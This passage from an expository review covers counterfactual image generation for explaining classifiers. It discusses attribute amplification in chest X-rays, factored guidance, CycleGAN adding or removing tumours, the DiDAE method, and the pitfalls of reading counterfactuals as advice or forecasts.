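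Passing the test doesn't prove that the visible edit was responsible either. Two networks trained on similar data can share a weakness, and a pattern that exploits it will fool both. SCE had the best carry-over rates in the table, but it often painted masks and textures onto faces, which then no longer looked natural. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to the gain, which they measure on real photographs. They reason that a meaningless pattern would not improve the classifier. They admit, though, that the gain is a coarse measure and depends on who labels the counterfactuals.

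### Attributes that nobody asked to change

Labels often have too little effect on a generator. A common remedy, used by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, is an extra training step that adjusts the generator until a separate model can predict the requested labels from the image. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found that this step exaggerates attributes that should have stayed the same.

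For example, suppose an X-ray shows a mild pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The predictor gives the disease a probability of 65%, but the training target is 100% because the recorded label is "diseased". When a user changes only the patient's race, the training still rewards the generator for raising the predicted probability of disease from 65% towards 100%, so the patient looks sicker. A healthy patient would look healthier for the same reason.

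Xia and colleagues tested whether counterfactual chest X-rays preserve attributes that were not meant to change, using 62,336 images for training and 30,535 for testing. They used the AUC, which for a disease is the probability that a predictor scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. If an attribute is unchanged, its AUC should be about the same on the counterfactuals as on real images.

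| Attribute changed | Attribute that should stay the same | AUC on real images | AUC after the additional training | AUC with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Disease | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Disease | Race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Race | Disease | 94.2% | 96.4% | 94.3% |

A higher AUC here means the images show the disease or race more clearly than real X-rays do, so it is not an improvement.

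Xia and colleagues' remedy (last column) uses soft labels. For attributes that shouldn't change, the training target becomes the predictor's output on the original image, which is 65% in the example. This removed nearly all the exaggeration. It also made the images better training data for predicting sex, but not race. A predictor of sex trained only on images with a changed sex had an AUC on real X-rays of 79.6% before the remedy and 90.0% after it, compared with 99.6% when trained on real images. In the same comparison for race, the AUC was 81.6% before and 81.2% after.

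In diffusion models, guidance causes a similar problem. If a user changes "not smiling" to "smiling" and sets a high guidance strength, the model strengthens every label it receives, including the person's age and sex. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* shows a face that became older and gained glasses when the user had asked only for a smile. Its remedy is to divide the labels into two groups, each with its own strength:

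$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega_{\text{aff}}\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_{\text{aff}}) - \epsilon_\varnothing\bigr] + \omega_{\text{inv}}\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y_{\text{inv}}) - \epsilon_\varnothing\bigr]$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the noise prediction without labels. The group $y_{\text{aff}}$ contains the label the user changes and anything it causes, and $y_{\text{inv}}$ contains the other labels. A strength of 1 adds no exaggeration, so one might set $\omega_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $\omega_{\text{aff}} = 3$. The method works with an existing model as long as the model encodes each label separately.

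Changing the sex in chest X-rays raised the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 percentage points with ordinary guidance, but by only 0.6 with factored guidance. The rise was 5.7 points for the autoencoder with soft labels, much more than Xia and colleagues had reported for soft labels, perhaps because the two studies used different baselines. The difference between ordinary and factored guidance is still strong evidence that guidance causes much of the exaggeration in diffusion models.

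Factored guidance can protect only recorded attributes, and it relies on the user's assumptions about which labels affect which others. The guidance strengths were chosen by trial and error. The model also wasn't trained on partly removed labels, which might matter more with many groups or strong guidance.

Comparing AUCs before and after an edit catches exaggeration only if the predictor itself is reliable. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, tested this with artificial brain scans, which come in pairs that differ only in one small deformation. The correct counterfactual is therefore known. If $z$ is the correct change and $\tilde z$ the change the generator made, they calculate

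$$E = \frac{\tilde z \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\lVert \tilde z \rVert^2 - E^2 \lVert z \rVert^2}$$

$E$ is the fraction of the correct change that the generator made, and $A$ is the size of everything else it changed. If the correct change is (3, 0) and the generator makes the change (2.7, 1), then $E = 0.9$ and $A = 1$.

One study compared a normalizing flow with a hierarchical autoencoder. The flow did better on the usual test: a separate classifier recognised the deformation in 98.0% of the flow's images and 83.9% of the autoencoder's. But the autoencoder generally came closer to the correct change and altered less of the rest of the brain. In one example, the flow made changes throughout the brain, and the classifier still gave a probability close to 1 that the edit had succeeded. A high classifier score can therefore be misleading, although the ranking of the two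 generators may not apply elsewhere because the study used a single kind of deformation in artificial scans.

Real X-rays have no known correct counterfactual, so the best one can do is remove obvious shortcuts from the predictor. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trains separate disease classifiers for X-rays taken from the front and from the back, because the direction correlates with disease. It also allows for the possibility that the generator changes the direction as a side effect of another edit.

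### Medical findings that appear or disappear

Some generators learn to produce images that collectively resemble a target collection. If 20% of the source scans and 60% of the target scans show a tumour, the generator must add a tumour to at least 40% of the source scans to match the target collection. It can do this without any evidence that a particular patient has a tumour.

Cohen and colleagues showed that CycleGAN, a pair of adversarial networks, can add or remove tumours when it translates scans, despite its cycle-consistency penalty. Half of the source scans had tumours, and the researchers varied the share in the target collection from 0% to 100%. The translated scans should have kept whatever the originals showed, but a ​separate classifier found more tumours in the translations of 300 new scans as the target share rose. The network removed tumours when all the target scans were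 healthy and added them when all the target scans had tumours.

That classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the example images show the same trend. A conditional adversarial network trained on pairs of scans gave steadier tumour counts. However, some tumours in its images still grew or shrank depending on the training mixture while the classifier's diagnosis stayed correct, so counting diagnoses can miss these changes.

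Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, since nobody would normally train on such unbalanced collections. They were also translating between types of scan, where the disease should stay the same. A swap from "healthy" to "diseased" is supposed to add signs of the disease. But it can also add any other finding more common among the diseased patients, which is also why the swap in an earlier example made a healthy 55-year-old look older.

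One safeguard is to have an expert outline the finding in the original scan and check whether it survives in the generated one. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests penalising errors inside such outlines during training. *Cross-modality (CT-MRI) prior augmented deep learning for robust lung tumor segmentation* (2019) added a training term for the tumour region when turning CT scans into MRI scans. The distribution of brightness inside the tumours was then much closer to that of real MRI scans than with CycleGAN (a divergence of 0.069 compared with 1.69). This is encouraging, but the divergence was measured across whole collections of tumours, so it doesn't show that each patient's scan kept the right one. Outlines also can't prevent the generator from inventing a finding outside them.

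Recent models still make unrequested medical changes, although the evidence is of changes milder than adding or removing a whole tumour. Xia and colleagues' autoencoder exaggerated signs of pleural effusion when they changed only the patient's sex or race. In one example from *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, asking a diffusion model for a different breast density also added circular skin markers to the mammogram, though skin markers aren't a disease. Factored guidance prevented this in that example. It is still unknown how often current models add or remove an entire tumour.

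Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not diagnose patients from translated scans without tools to verify the translation. They don't object to using such scans as extra training data for other networks, where a few wrong images may do little harm.

### Several changes in one picture

A counterfactual for a blond-hair classifier may change a person's hair, make-up and apparent sex at once. A viewer who expects the classifier to use hair will probably attribute the changed prediction to hair alone. This can happen even if the classifier uses all three features, so the problem differs from a generator adding features that the classifier ignores. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend that each counterfactual ideally change a single concept, and that a set of them together cover everything the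 classifier uses.

The Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE), which Bender and Morik proposed and Bender, Kunz and colleagues later extended, tries to do this. It uses the output of a foundation model, a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images, such as CLIP. A dictionary then describes this output as a combination of many directions, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person could name. To find out which directions a classifier uses, the extended version goes through these steps for each image:

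1. Compute the foundation model's output $z$ and the amount $c_k$ of each direction $v_k$ in it. Invert the image to obtain the noise that preserves details such as pose and layout.
2. Choose one direction and move its amount to the highest or lowest value found in a separate set of images, $c'_k$:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

3. Use a simple linear imitation of the classifier to predict whether this edit would flip the decision, and skip the edit if not.
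4. Decode $z'$ with the stored noise and run the real classifier on the new image.
5. Encode the new image again. The flip counts as verified if the real decision changed and the amount of $v_k$ moved the right way.

Suppose the imitation gives an image a score of −3, and each unit of a direction adds 2 to the score. Reaching the boundary at zero takes 1.5 more units. If the image already contains 0.4 units and the highest recorded amount is 1.6, the method can add only 1.2, so it skips this edit.

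The last two steps remove most of the predicted flips. For the fireboats, the imitation predicted 444 flips from changing the water jet. The real classifier changed its decision in 109 of those cases, and 92 of those passed the final check. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only 4 verified ones. It would have ranked second based on the imitation alone.

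The extended study's main example is a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Of the dictionary's 6,144 directions, the one with the most verified flips changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the class. Railway tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, followed by graffiti. Earlier research had reported that classifiers associate graffiti with freight cars, but the connection with tracks was new. The researchers then retrained the classifier with counterfactuals that changed the tracks but kept the original label. Its average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

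The edits changed more than the tracks. The direction stands for a central view along a receding track, and increasing it often recomposed the whole scene and removed the car. The classifier called the empty track a freight car, which shows that it associates this view with freight cars, but not how much the view matters when a car is present. On the real photographs with tracks, the classifier was wrong about only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars, so the shortcut seems to have done little harm. The first author also decided which directions were legitimate and chose some of the example pictures by eye.

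The final check confirms that the chosen direction moved the right way, but not that everything else stayed the same. How well DiDAE separates features depends on the images. In Bender, Kunz and colleagues' tests, its diversity score was 71.8% for the blond-hair classifiers but only 7.9% for tissue samples, where two counterfactuals of the same image changed almost the same things. The score for hair may be too high, because the network that measured the changes was trained on the same attribute labels as the dictionary.

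Changing one feature at a time also may not flip the decision when a classifier uses two features together. If it relies on hair and sex, for example, changing only the hair leaves the person's sex as evidence for the old class. This helps explain why DiDAE produced a flip that carried over for 58.9% of the faces, compared with 96.5% for SCE. A direction without verified flips may therefore still matter in combination with others.

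DiDAE made about 14 face counterfactuals per second, whereas SCE needed about 50 seconds for each one, so a DiDAE user can compare many single changes before drawing a conclusion. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people understand these images better, but they propose a blinded study with human judges. This would be worthwhile because standard scores often agree only weakly with people's opinions.

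### Reading the image as advice or as a forecast

A counterfactual image can be correct about the classifier and still mislead someone who uses it to decide what to do. Zeng and colleagues' method, for example, can erase a pacemaker from a chest X-ray. If a classifier then returns "healthy", the edited image correctly shows that the classifier relies on the pacemaker, but not that removing the device would make the patient healthy.

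Some researchers encourage people to read counterfactual images as advice. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* describes the images as showing a client "what the client should fix" to meet an administration's criteria. This can be reasonable if the client only wants the classifier to accept a new photograph and can make the change without altering anything else that matters. The client can easily check the advice by making the change, taking another photograph and running the classifier on it. But if the client wants to improve their health or finances, the classifier's new answer isn't evidence that they have.

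Counterfactual images are easier to mistake for forecasts in medicine, because a scan generated with the label changed to "healthy" looks like the same patient after a cure. But a treated patient may have scars or an implant, and will be older by the time the treatment has worked. Changing the disease label doesn't show these effects unless the training data and labels include them.

A generator that receives "treated" as its label can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose half of the patients have severe disease, with a fluid level of 10, and half have mild disease, with a level of 4. Treatment lowers the level by 2 in everyone. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The average levels in the two groups are then

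$$\text{treated: } 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8, \qquad \text{untreated: } 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$$

A perfect label swap from "untreated" to "treated" raises the average level by 1.6, so the treatment looks harmful. If the generator also receives the severity before treatment and holds it fixed, the level correctly falls by 2. In practice, though, datasets often omit the reasons for a doctor's decision.

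Stanley and colleagues write that counterfactual images can help doctors predict how a disease will progress and how treatment will affect an individual. They regard causal generative models as the best-founded way to produce such images. This position is reasonable if the causal graph is correct and includes the reasons for treatment. But their experiments tested whether a generator could add a deformation to an artificial scan, not whether it could predict a real patient's future. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* defines its scores more carefully, using "effectiveness" to mean how strongly the requested attribute appears in the image, not the effect of a treatment.

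Forecasts need a separate test, which for ageing can be a later scan of the same patient, as Pawlowski and colleagues suggested. Forecasts of a treatment's effect can be tested with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Changing the label on the untreated patients' scans from "untreated" to "treated" should produce images that, as a group, resemble the treated patients' scans. Even a perfect match would leave the individual forecasts uncertain, because many different pairings of untreated and treated scans could produce the same two groups.
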